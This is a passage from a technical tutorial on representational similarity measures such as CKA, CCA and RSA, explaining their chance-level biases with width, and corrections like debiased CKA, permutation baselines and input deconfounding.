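Shuffling the real recordings barely changed uncorrected CKA. The scores were slightly higher in the original order for functional MRI and equal in both orders for magnetoencephalography. They also rose across the layers of both networks whether or not the recordings were shuffled, so the rise is not evidence that later layers respond to the images more like the brain does.

Shuffled recordings, however, did not behave like random numbers. Murphy and colleagues suggest that uncorrected CKA partly detects a general pattern of brain activity, such as the typical response to looking at any image. They also tested whether the mean and standard deviation of each measured location could explain the difference, but random data generated with those statistics gave scores that matched those of ordinary random numbers.

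The participation ratio can explain the shuffled scores more simply, without assuming any similarity, general or specific, between the brain and the network. The average score after shuffling depends only on n and on how the variance in each dataset is spread across dimensions. Nearby locations in the brain respond similarly, so real recordings have fewer effective dimensions than independent noise of the same shape, and their chance level is lower. Noise that matches only the mean and standard deviation of each location lacks the correlations between locations, so its effective dimension remains high.

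### Adding noise can raise the score

If chance similarity grows with effective dimension, adding noise to a representation should sometimes make it look more similar to another one. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) observed this with a language model. They gave Qwen3-14B the captions of 1,024 images and asked it to imagine each scene. For each caption, they averaged the model's final-layer activations over 128 generated tokens and compared these averages with the representations of the images in DINOv2, a vision model.

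They then added isotropic noise to the averaged activations 100 times. Uncorrected CKA with the vision model increased, although the noise contained no information about the images. Debiased CKA did not increase. This difference matters for their study of whether averaging over tokens improves a representation, because with uncorrected CKA, a change in the amount of noise alone could have looked like an improvement.

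A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose two layers are recorded on 1,000 inputs, and each spreads its variance evenly over 30 directions. The first has 4,096 features, and we add isotropic noise to it with as much total variance as the original signal. The noise increases the norm of the Gram matrix by only about 5%, because it is spread so thinly, and this lowers the contribution of the original signal by the same percentage. But the noise also adds to every diagonal entry, which raises the score by about 0.028. The new score is

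$$
0.95\times\text{old score}+0.028
$$

so the noise raises any score that was below about 0.55. A score of 0.10 becomes 0.12, and a score of 0.30 becomes 0.31. More noise eventually lowers higher scores. With ten times as much noise variance as signal variance, a score of 0.30 drops to 0.26, while a score of 0.10 rises to 0.17.

### Narrow kernels

CKA can also replace dot products with a kernel, a function that assigns a similarity to each pair of inputs. With the Gaussian kernel, an input has a similarity of 1 with itself, and the similarity between two inputs falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. The researcher chooses a bandwidth, which controls how quickly the similarity falls.

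When the kernel's bandwidth is narrow, almost every off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is close to 0, so the matrix approaches the identity whatever the data. This has much the same effect as a very large number of features. At a bandwidth of 0.1, Gröger and colleagues found uncorrected scores near 1 between vision and language models, but for most pairs of models these scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of shuffled data. A researcher who tried several bandwidths and kept the one with the highest score would probably choose the least informative setting.

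### Which other measures drift with width

The diagonal problem does not affect every measure that compares distances. Gröger and colleagues generated pairs of unrelated datasets from Gaussian noise and from heavy-tailed distributions, which produce more extreme values. The datasets had 128 to 4,096 examples and 128 to 2,048 features, and each pair was scored with a range of similarity measures. Linear CKA rose strongly with the ratio of features to examples, as the formula predicts. Scores were slightly lower for heavy-tailed noise, which makes sense because extreme values concentrate variance, which lowers the participation ratio.

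Their mean CCA score peaked where the number of features roughly equaled the number of examples, then fell in proportion to n/p. This is the constant below 1 that results from dividing by the layers' width instead of their rank, so the fall doesn't mean that CCA becomes informative again in very wide layers. Projection-weighted CCA stayed near its maximum past that point, and SVCCA hardly changed with width because it first reduced each dataset to a small, fixed number of directions.

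The table gives the chance levels of four other scores for two unrelated, equally wide layers of isotropic noise. The last row assumes 1,000 examples.

| Measure | p = n/10 | p = n | p = 10n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Procrustes similarity | −0.21 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| RSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, k = 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

### Procrustes: rotating noise onto noise

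Procrustes analysis finds the rotation of Y that brings it closest to X and measures the remaining distance. Gröger and colleagues turn this distance into a similarity by dividing it by the norm of Y and subtracting the result from 1, so the similarity is 1 when two layers differ only by a rotation.

In their tests, this score also drifted upward with width. We have already seen that two matrices of the same width with the same Gram matrix always differ by a rotation. As unrelated noise layers get wider, their Gram matrices become more and more alike, so some rotation carries one layer almost exactly onto the other. For two large layers with equal variance and at least as many features as examples, random-matrix theory gives a chance level of

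$$
1-\sqrt{\frac{n}{2p}}
$$

The Procrustes score of unrelated layers is about −0.41 when the layers are very narrow and approaches 1 when they are very wide. It crosses zero when the width is about 0.38 times the number of examples. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning, and a positive score can be well below what noise would produce.

### RSA: the same distances without the diagonal

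Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a standard method in neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each representation and correlates the two lists. In the synthetic tests by Gröger and colleagues, RSA's chance level stayed near zero at every width.

Linear CKA can be computed from the same distances. Josse and Holmes show how to write it as the overlap between two tables of squared distances, after subtracting the row and column means from each. Every table has zeros on the diagonal, because an input is at distance zero from itself, and positive numbers elsewhere. In wide noise, those positive numbers are all close to 2p. Both tables therefore have the same contrast between zero and 2p, which raises CKA.

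RSA leaves out the diagonal of each distance matrix, and correlation subtracts the average of the remaining distances, so only the variation in distance between pairs of inputs is left. If we randomly shuffle the inputs in X but not in Y, each pair in X is equally likely to be matched with any pair in Y, so the correlation averages exactly zero over shuffles. This holds for any width and any data, and for rank correlations too.

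RSA can also avoid inflating the similarity of related layers. For the related Gaussian layers described earlier, a version of RSA that correlates squared distances in X with squared distances in Y gives about ρ² at any width. Where the true value was 0.25, linear CKA rose from 0.32 to 0.93 as the layers grew from n/10 to 10n features, but this version of RSA would stay near 0.25. The usual versions, which use ranks or other distances, have the same chance level but may give a different value for related layers.

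### Nearest neighbors: a chance level without width

Mutual nearest neighbors depends only on which inputs are close together. For each input, we list the k nearest neighbors in X and the k nearest in Y, and calculate the fraction of neighbors that appear in both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs.

The chance level follows from simple counting. An input has n − 1 possible neighbors, and each list contains k of them. If the representations are unrelated, any neighbor on the first list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the second. The lists are expected to share k²/(n − 1) inputs, and dividing by k gives

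$$
\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]=\frac{k}{n-1}
$$

Gröger and colleagues prove this for unrelated, independent samples without tied distances. The average over all shuffles is the same for any dataset without ties, because shuffling makes every pair of inputs equally likely to replace a given pair of neighbors.

The formula does not include width, so with 1,024 inputs and k = 10, the chance level is 0.0098 whether a layer has 100 features or 100,000. A researcher can use the same k for every comparison, whereas each model's design fixes its width. The chance level does depend on the number of inputs and on k. It rises to 0.10 with 101 inputs and k = 10, and to about 0.10 with 1,024 inputs and k = 100.

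Nearest-neighbor scores are low because their chance level is low, so they are not comparable with CKA. When Wang and colleagues compared their averaged language-model activations with the vision model, debiased CKA was 0.41 and the nearest-neighbor score was 0.154, about 16 times its chance level. They still preferred debiased CKA as their main measure because the nearest-neighbor score depends on the choice of k and is sensitive to sampling noise, especially in small datasets.

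Mutual nearest neighbors also ignores how far apart the neighbors are. Moving a tight group of inputs far from the others can leave every neighbor list unchanged, even though it changes most of the distances that CKA and RSA compare. Two layers can therefore get a perfect score on this measure even if their clusters are arranged quite differently.

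## Correcting for chance similarity

Debiased CKA corrects linear CKA by leaving out the diagonals of the Gram matrices, which cause the chance similarity. A more general method keeps the index unchanged, estimates its chance level by shuffling the examples, and counts only the excess over that level. Both methods bring the average score of unrelated layers to about zero, but neither guarantees that a given score is reliable, and debiased CKA can make related layers look less similar than they are.

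### Debiased CKA

Up to a constant, the numerator of linear CKA estimates the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of how strongly two variables depend on each other. The denominator contains the HSIC of each layer with itself. Let k(x, x′) be the dot product of two inputs' activations in the first layer, and l(x, x′) the same for the second layer. For inputs x, x′ and x″ drawn independently,

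$$
\mathrm{HSIC}=\mathbb{E}\left[k(x,x')\,l(x,x')\right]-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[k(x,x')\,l(x,x'')\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[k(x,x')\right]\mathbb{E}\left[l(x,x')\right]
$$

The last two terms do the work of centering.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, look for the bias in each of these terms. The usual estimate of the first term averages K_ij L_ij over all n² pairs (i, j), including the n pairs where i equals j. But x and x′ are supposed to be separate draws, so the average should cover only the n(n − 1) pairs of different examples. Likewise, the second term needs three different examples and the third needs four.

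Sums over different examples are slow to compute directly. Song and colleagues, in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (2007), found a shortcut. Set the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero, call the results K̃ and L̃, and compute

$$
\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left(\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}L_{ij}+\frac{\sum_i r_i\,\sum_i t_i}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2\sum_i r_i t_i}{n-2}\right)
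$$

Here r_i is the sum of row i in K̃, and t_i is the sum of row i in L̃. The first term adds up K_ij L_ij over all pairs of different examples. The middle term multiplies the sum of all entries in K̃ by the sum of all entries in L̃. The last term multiplies each example's row sum in K̃ by its row sum in L̃ and adds up the products. *Post-selection inference with HSIC-Lasso* (2020) gives this formula next to the older one, whose bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/n.

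Debiased CKA uses the new estimate in all three places:

$$
\mathrm{CKA}_u=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_u(L,L)}}
$$

Four inputs are the fewest for which this works. Suppose each layer has one feature, with values (1, 1, −1, −1) in the first layer and (1, −1, 1, −1) in the second. Then

$$
\tilde K=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&-1&-1\\1&0&-1&-1\\-1&-1&0&1\\-1&-1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
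\tilde L=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&1&-1\\-1&0&-1&1\\1&-1&0&-1\\-1&1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

Every row of either matrix sums to −1, so each matrix sums to −4. The first term is −4, the middle term is 16/6, and the last term is −4. Their sum divided by n(n − 3) = 4 is −4/3. The same calculation comparing each layer with itself gives 8/3, so debiased CKA is (−4/3)/(8/3) = −0.5.

### Why the score can be negative

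Uncorrected CKA between these two layers is 0 because their features are perpendicular. Each layer has a participation ratio of 1, so the chance level, which is the average CKA over all shuffles, is 1/3. The corrected score is negative because the two layers are less similar than unrelated layers are on average.

Shuffling the second layer gives three equally likely results. Uncorrected CKA is 1 in one case and 0 in the other two, while debiased CKA is 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which averages to zero. The average debiased CKA over all shuffles is exactly zero for any two datasets, as long as the denominator isn't zero. This is because averaging L̃ over every shuffle makes all its off-diagonal entries equal, and the HSIC estimate between any layer and such a matrix is zero.

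We can also write the correction in terms of the chance level. If every input is equally far from the layer's mean activation and both layers have the same participation ratio, then

$$
\mathrm{CKA}_u=\frac{\mathrm{CKA}-c}{1-c}
$$

where c is the chance level of uncorrected CKA. In the example, this is (0 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3), or −0.5 again. The formula also undoes the inflation of real similarity. In the last section, two related layers with a true CKA of 0.25 scored 0.93 when they had ten times as many features as examples. The chance level was 0.91, and before rounding the formula gives back 0.25.

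The correction adds little noise. For wide, unrelated layers, debiased CKA has a standard deviation of about √2/n, which is 0.0014 for 1,000 examples and 0.03 for 50.

Murphy and colleagues applied debiased CKA to the brain recordings for which uncorrected CKA had given high scores. Debiased CKA correctly gave about zero for random numbers and shuffled recordings. It gave small positive scores for functional MRI in the original order, but detected no similarity for magnetoencephalography, even in the original order.

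### A ratio of unbiased estimates is slightly biased

Each HSIC estimate is unbiased, but debiased CKA is not, because it divides one estimate by the square root of the product of two others. *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) notes that even the square root of an unbiased HSIC estimate is biased. Suppose the true value is 1 and the estimate is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The estimate averages 1, but its square root averages about 0.97, and 1 divided by its square root averages about 1.12.

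Chun and colleagues derive the resulting bias in CKA from the variances and covariances of the three estimates. The bias shrinks as the number of examples grows. Averaging each HSIC estimate over several independent experiments before taking the ratio can shrink it further, but averaging the finished CKA scores would not. Unrelated layers with independent examples don't have this bias, because their average over shuffles is exactly zero.

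### The modified RV coefficient

The modified RV coefficient is a simpler correction for linear CKA. It sets the diagonals of the two centered Gram matrices to zero and computes their normalized overlap, without the two additional terms in Song and colleagues' formula. Murphy and colleagues found that both it and debiased CKA stayed near zero at every width on their random matrices. They used only debiased CKA after that because it works with any kernel, while the modified RV coefficient works only with dot products.

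The missing terms can matter when there are very few examples. Each row of a centered Gram matrix sums to zero, so the off-diagonal entries in a row add up to minus the diagonal entry. In very wide layers, this makes nearly all the off-diagonal entries negative, which counts as agreement between the layers. For two unrelated layers with 10,000 isotropic features and 50 examples, the modified RV coefficient is about 0.8, while debiased CKA still averages zero. The effect is much smaller for the random matrices of Murphy and colleagues, only about 0.01 even at 250,000 columns.

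### When only some neurons are recorded

Debiased CKA corrects for a limited number of examples, but brain recordings also capture only a small fraction of the neurons in a region. Chun and colleagues show that this makes debiased CKA too low.

The cause is similar to that of the diagonal problem. The numerator pairs neurons from one population with neurons from the other, while the denominator pairs neurons within each population, including each neuron with itself. With few neurons, these self-pairings make up a large share of the total, so the denominator is too large.

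Let m_X and m_Y be the numbers of recorded neurons. Let γ_X and γ_Y be the participation ratios that we would find with unlimited inputs and every neuron in the population. If all neurons have the same variance and the HSIC estimates themselves vary little, then

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CKA}_u\right]\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma_X-1}{m_X}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma_Y-1}{m_Y}\right)}}
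$$

Chun and colleagues tested this on artificial neurons. The inputs were 300-dimensional Gaussian vectors, and each neuron's response was a randomly weighted sum of the input dimensions. The weights for both populations came from the same distribution, so the true CKA was 1. With 200 neurons sampled from each population, each factor under the root is 1 + 299/200 = 2.495, and the expected score is 1/2.495, or about 0.40.

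| Neurons sampled from each population | Expected debiased CKA (true CKA is 1) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 |
| 5,000 | 0.94 |

More inputs would not help, because the formula does not contain n.

Murphy and colleagues took debiased CKA's score of zero on random matrices as a sign that it no longer depends on the number of features. Chun and colleagues object that this holds only when the true CKA is zero. Zero divided by any factor is still zero, so testing on random matrices can't show whether the number of features still scales the score.

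Their own estimator removes the self-pairings from the denominator by averaging only over pairs of different neurons. It needs the activations themselves, because a Gram matrix already sums the contributions of all neurons. They tested it on recordings from two monkeys shown thousands of photographs, with about 1,000 electrodes per animal spread over three visual areas. When they compared two separate sets of electrodes from the same area of the same animal, the correct value was 1. Debiased CKA was far too low and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, whereas the new estimator came close to 1 even with few electrodes.

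The correction also changes how to interpret comparisons between brains and networks. The network layers resembled the early area V1 more than the late area IT, but the two monkeys also resembled each other more in V1, with a corrected CKA of about 0.6, than in IT, where it was about 0.3. Relative to these values, the networks matched both areas about equally well, so their lower similarity to IT need not mean that image networks are poor models of late vision.

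This problem does not arise when the researcher records every unit in a network layer, because there is no larger population to estimate. Debiased CKA then already measures the similarity of the two layers. The problem returns if someone computes debiased CKA on a random subset of units to save memory and treats the result as the score of the full layers.

Using the neuron correction where it isn't needed can cause errors. Gröger and colleagues tested it on synthetic layers with independent features. The corrected score stayed near its maximum at every width when the layers shared a signal, far above debiased CKA, and varied widely around zero when they did not. It was unstable because different features of pure noise are unrelated, so once the correction removes each feature's pairing with itself, the estimator divides by a number close to zero.

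### The permutation baseline

Debiased CKA required a derivation that works only for HSIC. Gröger and colleagues avoid such derivations by estimating the chance level from the data. For one pair of layers, the algorithm is:

1. Compute the score s between X and Y.
2. Put the rows of Y in a random order and compute the score again. Do this M times, with a new order each time.
3. Sort the M shuffled scores and s into one list, from lowest to highest. The critical value τ is the score at position (1 − α)(M + 1), rounded up, where α is the false-positive rate one is willing to accept.
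4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, add 1, and divide by M + 1. This is the p-value.
5. Subtract τ from s and divide by the distance from τ to the highest possible score:

$$
s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)
$$

Suppose the observed CKA is 0.62 and τ is 0.50. The calibrated score is (0.62 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.24. An observed score of 0.49 becomes 0, and a score of 1 stays at 1.

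With α = 0.05 and 200 shuffles, the list has 201 scores and τ is the 191st. If the layers are unrelated and every pairing of their rows is equally likely, then s is equally likely to be at any position in the list. Its chance of being among the ten scores above τ is therefore 10/201, slightly less than 5%. This holds regardless of the width of the layers, the distribution of their activations, or the formula for the score. The smallest possible p-value is 1/201, about 0.005, so a researcher who needs stronger evidence must run more shuffles.

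Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. In their tests with 50 random seeds, τ settled after about 50 shuffles, but the calibrated scores of unrelated data took 100 to 200 to settle. This adds little computing time for CKA, because each shuffle only rearranges a Gram matrix that has already been computed. With 200 shuffles, the calibration took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card. CCA and Procrustes take longer because they repeat a matrix decomposition for each shuffle.

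Anyone who reports the best score among many pairs of layers has to repeat the whole search on shuffled data, because calibrating each pair separately does not account for selecting the best score.

### How well the baseline works

Gröger and colleagues found that the false-positive rate on unrelated data stayed at or below 5% for every combination of examples and features they tested. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly as the signal became stronger. When heavy noise obscured the shared signal, raw scores remained at about 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores dropped to nearly zero. The same happened with heavy-tailed noise.

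They also compared calibrated CKA with debiased CKA on 1,024 examples at many widths, and the two agreed closely with and without a shared signal. We should expect this agreement if the layers have equal participation ratios and the chance scores vary little. In that case τ is close to the chance level c, so the calibrated score is close to (CKA − c)/(1 − c), which is also the formula for debiased CKA.

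Calibrated and debiased scores differ more when there are few examples. For 50 examples and a participation ratio of 10 in both layers, chance scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, which puts τ near 0.24. A score of 0.23 then has a calibrated value of 0 but a debiased value of about 0.03. Debiased CKA is the better choice for averaging over many comparisons because it keeps negative scores and the weak similarity that calibration removes as indistinguishable from chance.

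A calibrated score also depends on the scale of the original index. Squaring CKA, for example, changes the score from 0.62 to 0.38 and τ from 0.50 to 0.25. The p-value stays the same because squaring doesn't change the order of the scores, but the calibrated score drops from 0.24 to 0.18. A calibrated score of 0.24 therefore doesn't mean that the layers are 24% alike, and one can't compare it with a calibrated score from another index.

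Researchers can also use shuffling to check debiased CKA. When Wang and colleagues shuffled which image went with which text, their averaged language-model activations no longer scored higher than noisy copies of those activations. So averaging does not raise the score of unrelated representations just by reducing noise.

### When shuffling individual examples is wrong

The permutation baseline works only if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every pairing is equally likely when the layers are unrelated. Tokens from the same text and frames from the same video are not exchangeable.

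For example, suppose a dataset has 10 videos, each with 100 nearly identical frames, and two unrelated layers each give every video a random activation with 500 isotropic features. There are 1,000 rows but only 10 distinct inputs, so uncorrected CKA is about 500/510, or 0.98. Shuffling all 1,000 frames breaks up the videos, and the average score drops to about 0.009. The calibrated score for the two unrelated layers is then about 0.98, with the smallest possible p-value.

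Debiased CKA has the same problem. It removes the product of each frame with itself but keeps the frame's products with the 99 near-copies from the same video, so it also gives about 0.98.

If we instead shuffle whole videos and keep the frames of each in order, the baseline rises to 0.98 and the apparent similarity disappears. Gröger and colleagues also mention shuffling only within groups, which here means shuffling the frames within each video. This tests only for agreement about individual frames, because the videos stay matched and the baseline therefore includes any agreement about which videos are similar.

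Shuffling whole groups requires enough groups. Three videos have only six possible orders, so about one shuffle in six reproduces the true pairing and the p-value can't fall much below 0.17. Groups of different sizes, such as texts with different numbers of tokens, can't be swapped directly. Using one row per text or video, as Wang and colleagues do with their 1,024 captions, is often easier, though it leaves fewer examples.

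### Above chance does not mean similar

With many examples, even a tiny similarity is easy to detect. For 10,000 examples, debiased CKA scores that arise by chance have a standard deviation of about 0.00014. A score of 0.001 is about seven standard deviations above chance, even though the layers have almost nothing in common.

Gröger and colleagues found that all 204 of their pairs of vision and language models were significantly more similar than chance, most of them with a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. This was true for both CKA and nearest neighbors. The p-values therefore could not show which models were more alike or whether the similarity grew with model size, which depend on the size of the score.

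### No correction for a constant score

Shuffling the examples can't correct an index that the theorem covers. Past the threshold, mean squared CCA is 1 however the examples are paired, so the critical value and the p-value are both 1 and the calibrated score is 0/0. Software may return any number for this score, because it divides one rounding error by another.

In the version of CCA that divides by width, the constant is below 1 and the calibrated score is exactly 0. Gröger and colleagues report that calibrated CCA scores stay at 0 for unrelated data of every width. But for layers past the threshold, two copies of the same network would also score 0. A researcher can easily recognize this case because all the shuffled scores are identical.

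Whitening wide layers causes the same failure in debiased CKA, which cancels the constant off-diagonal entries and also becomes 0/0.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two networks are compared on the same inputs, and some of those inputs are alike before either network processes them. For example, two photographs with a bright sky have similar pixels, so a layer that does little more than filter pixels will give them similar activations. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* that this similarity between inputs can make networks with random weights look nearly identical.

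One experiment started with ResNet-18, an image network trained on the large ImageNet photo collection. Adding strong noise to every weight produced two random networks, whose first layers had a CKA of 0.99 on 20 CIFAR-10 images. The original network and a version trained further on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95, although those two should have much more in common.

Neither debiasing nor correcting against a shuffled baseline removes this kind of similarity. It lies in the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrices, which debiased CKA keeps. It also depends on the correct pairing of examples, so it is absent from the shuffled baseline and counts as similarity above chance.

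Cui and colleagues remove it by regression. Let K⁰ be the Gram matrix of the raw inputs. They find the multiple of K⁰ that best fits K and subtract it:

$$
K'=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}K^0_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K^0_{ij})^2}
$$

They do the same for L and compute CKA from what remains. For centered data, the result is essentially a partial correlation. If each layer has a CKA of a or b with the inputs and the layers have a CKA of s with each other, the remaining similarity is

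$$
\frac{s-ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}
$$

When all three values are 0.9, this gives 0.47. When s is 0.81 and the other two are still 0.9, it gives 0, because the inputs account for all of the similarity between the layers.

The adjustment reversed the order in the ResNet example. The random networks dropped to 0.43, and the pair of trained networks to 0.72.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the ImageNet network and counted how many pairs scored above the range for random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, uncorrected CKA identified none of the 50 pairs when the random networks came from added noise, and 28% when they came from permuted weights. The adjusted score identified all of them in both cases. From the fifth block on, the adjusted score identified at most 4%. This may not be a failure of the score, because networks trained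 on different images may really differ in their later layers.

The adjusted values warrant caution. Subtracting one Gram matrix from another can produce negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix can't have, so Cui and colleagues set these to zero. This makes the diagonal entries nonnegative again but brings back some chance similarity. They also use the uncorrected form of CKA, and with only 20 images, chance may explain part of the similarity of 0.43 that remained between random networks. The regression also assumes that a layer's similarities are a multiple of the input similarities plus something unrelated. For ResNet-18, adding higher powers of the input similarities hardly improved the fit except in the deepest layers, where it helped slightly. For text, the researcher must first decide what counts as similarity between raw inputs.

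Whether to remove similarity inherited from the inputs depends on the research question. Two layers that both preserve the distances between images represent those images similarly, even if neither has learned anything. A brain researcher may want to count this similarity, but someone testing whether two networks learned the same features will not.

The artificial neurons of Chun and colleagues show how much the choice matters. Each population of 200 neurons is also a random linear layer with 200 units, and both layers receive the same 300-dimensional inputs. The correct similarity is 1 if the units are samples from a larger population, and 0.40, the debiased CKA, if they are the complete layers. Each layer has a CKA of about 0.63 with the inputs, and 0.63 × 0.63 is 0.40, so subtracting the similarity that comes from the shared inputs, without the eigenvalue step, leaves 0.

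In a similar test, Gröger and colleagues passed the same Gaussian inputs through two unrelated random networks and found that raw CKA rose with width while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. For linear layers, Chun and colleagues' formula predicts a score near zero only if the inputs have many more dimensions than the layers have units. Photographs have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels, because neighboring pixels are nearly the same. A calibrated score near zero for random Gaussian inputs therefore does not mean that random networks will score near zero on real images.

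## Matching layers to layers

To see how the layers of two networks correspond, researchers often measure the similarity between every layer of one and every layer of the other. They plot the scores as a heatmap, with one row per layer of the first network and one column per layer of the second. For each layer of the first network, they take the layer of the second with the highest score as its best match.

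This method assumes that scores in the same row are comparable. But the chance level of CCA depends on the widths of the two layers, and the chance level of linear CKA depends on their participation ratios. Widths and participation ratios change from layer to layer, so every cell has its own chance level, and a layer can look like the best match only because its chance level is high.

### The same column wins every row

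Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the layers with the largest effective dimension have the highest chance level for linear CKA. Each row of the comparison matrix compares one layer of the first network with every layer of the second, so the column with the largest participation ratio has the highest chance level in every row.

For example, take two networks with three layers each, recorded on 200 inputs. In both networks the participation ratios are 10, 40 and 120. Debiased CKA is 0.10 between corresponding layers and 0.05 between all others, so the correct match is twice as similar as any other. If every input is equally far from its layer's mean activation, uncorrected CKA gives the following scores, with chance levels in parentheses:

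| | Layer 1 of B | Layer 2 of B | Layer 3 of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 of A | 0.15 (0.05) | 0.14 (0.10) | 0.20 (0.17) |
| Layer 2 of A | 0.14 (0.10) | 0.28 (0.20) | 0.38 (0.35) |
| Layer 3 of A | 0.20 (0.17) | 0.38 (0.35) | 0.64 (0.60) |

All three layers of A match B's last layer, layer 3, because it has the most effective dimensions. The match doesn't show that A never gets beyond the early stages of what layer 3 does, or that layer 3 summarizes all of A.

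Chance levels can also produce regular patterns. Residual networks (ResNets) add the input of each block of layers to the block's output. When Kornblith and colleagues compared the layers of a 62-layer ResNet with each other, they found a grid pattern in which activations recorded after these additions resembled one another, but activations inside the blocks did not. Unrelated layers would give a similar grid if their participation ratios alternated between high and low. With 200 inputs and ratios of 120 after each addition and 10 inside the blocks, the chance levels would be 0.60 between two layers after additions, 0.05 between two layers inside blocks, and 0.17 between one of each.

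However, chance probably doesn't explain the real grid. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) reports a similar pattern in smaller ResNets, measured with a debiased estimator.

### Drawing the chance heatmap

A second heatmap that shows the chance level of every cell makes these effects visible. For linear CKA it takes very little computation:

1. Center each layer's activations, compute the Gram matrix K, and calculate the participation ratio γ = (tr K)² / ‖K‖².
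2. Fill in each cell with its chance level, c_ij = √(γ_i γ_j)/(n − 1).
3. Plot the result beside the observed heatmap, using the same color scale.

A heatmap comparing two 50-layer networks has 2,500 cells, but the heatmap expected by chance can be computed from only 100 participation ratios, one per layer. If the observed heatmap looks like the chance heatmap, its pattern is only weak evidence of how the layers correspond.

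For mean squared CCA, the chance level is the larger of the two ranks divided by n − 1. Other indexes may have no such formula, but shuffling works for any of them. This means recomputing the whole heatmap a few hundred times, each time with the examples in a new random order for the second network. Each cell's average over the shuffles is its chance level, and its 95th percentile can serve as a threshold.

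Gröger and colleagues use the same shuffle for all layers of the second network. This doesn't change the average of a single cell, but it affects comparisons between cells. Neighboring layers usually have similar activations, so their chance scores tend to rise and fall together, and separate shuffles would destroy this relationship.

It also helps to record which column has the highest score in each row after every shuffle. In the example with three layers, layer 3 would score highest in nearly every shuffle, because its chance level is more than ten standard deviations above layer 2's. An analyst who saw this would know not to trust the observed matches.

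Subtracting the chance heatmap from the observed one restores the correct match in all three rows, but it leaves the scores on different scales. The difference is 0.095 for the first pair of corresponding layers and 0.040 for the third, although both have a debiased CKA of 0.10. When all inputs are equally far from the mean, we can undo this too:

$$
\mathrm{CKA}_u=\frac{\mathrm{CKA}-c_{ij}}{\sqrt{(1-c_{ii})(1-c_{jj})}},\qquad c_{ii}=\frac{\gamma_i}{n-1},\quad c_{jj}=\frac{\gamma_j}{n-1}
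$$

This is the formula from the last section without the assumption that both layers have the same participation ratio. For real activations, computing debiased CKA directly is simpler and more accurate.

The chance heatmap of debiased CKA is zero everywhere. Shi and colleagues prove that the mean square of debiased CKA over all shuffles is exactly 2/(n(n − 3)) for any pair of layers, so every cell has the same standard deviation, about 0.007 for 200 examples. The chance heatmap of mutual nearest neighbors is also flat, with every cell equal to k/(n − 1).

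Setting a separate 95% threshold for each cell still produces false positives when the heatmap has many cells. If two unrelated networks have 2,500 pairs of layers, about 125 pairs will exceed their thresholds by chance. These pairs may cluster in the heatmap and look like a real match, because neighboring layers have similar scores. Reporting the highest score in the heatmap requires a separate correction, which the next section covers.

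### Ten networks with the same design

Kornblith and colleagues devised a test of whether a similarity index can match layers between networks. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer of each network, they used the index to find the most similar layer in every other network, then checked whether the two were at the same position. They excluded the output layer, which left nine candidates in each network, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

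| Index | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Linear HSIC is linear CKA without the denominator, so layers with large activations score highly against all layers. Dividing by the Frobenius norms of both Gram matrices raised layer-matching accuracy from 22.2% to 99.3%.

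CKA's accuracy also depended on the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, it matched layers correctly 99.1% of the time when the bandwidth was 0.4 times the median distance between examples, but only 80.6% of the time at 0.2. At the narrower bandwidth, two inputs at the median distance have a similarity of about 0.000004, so the score depends almost entirely on the closest pairs and the diagonal of the kernel matrix.

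These results are a large part of why CKA replaced CCA in so much later work. The table helps check whether the theorem about wide layers explains why CCA did so badly. It gives each layer's flattened width, which follows from the network's design, and the chance level of mean squared CCA between corresponding layers.

| Layers | Positions × channels | Features | Chance level, 50,000 training images | Chance level, 10,000 test images |
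|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 32 × 32 × 16 | 16,384 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3–5 | 16 × 16 × 32 | 8,192 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 8 × 8 × 64 | 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 7–8 | 6 × 6 × 64 | 2,304 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
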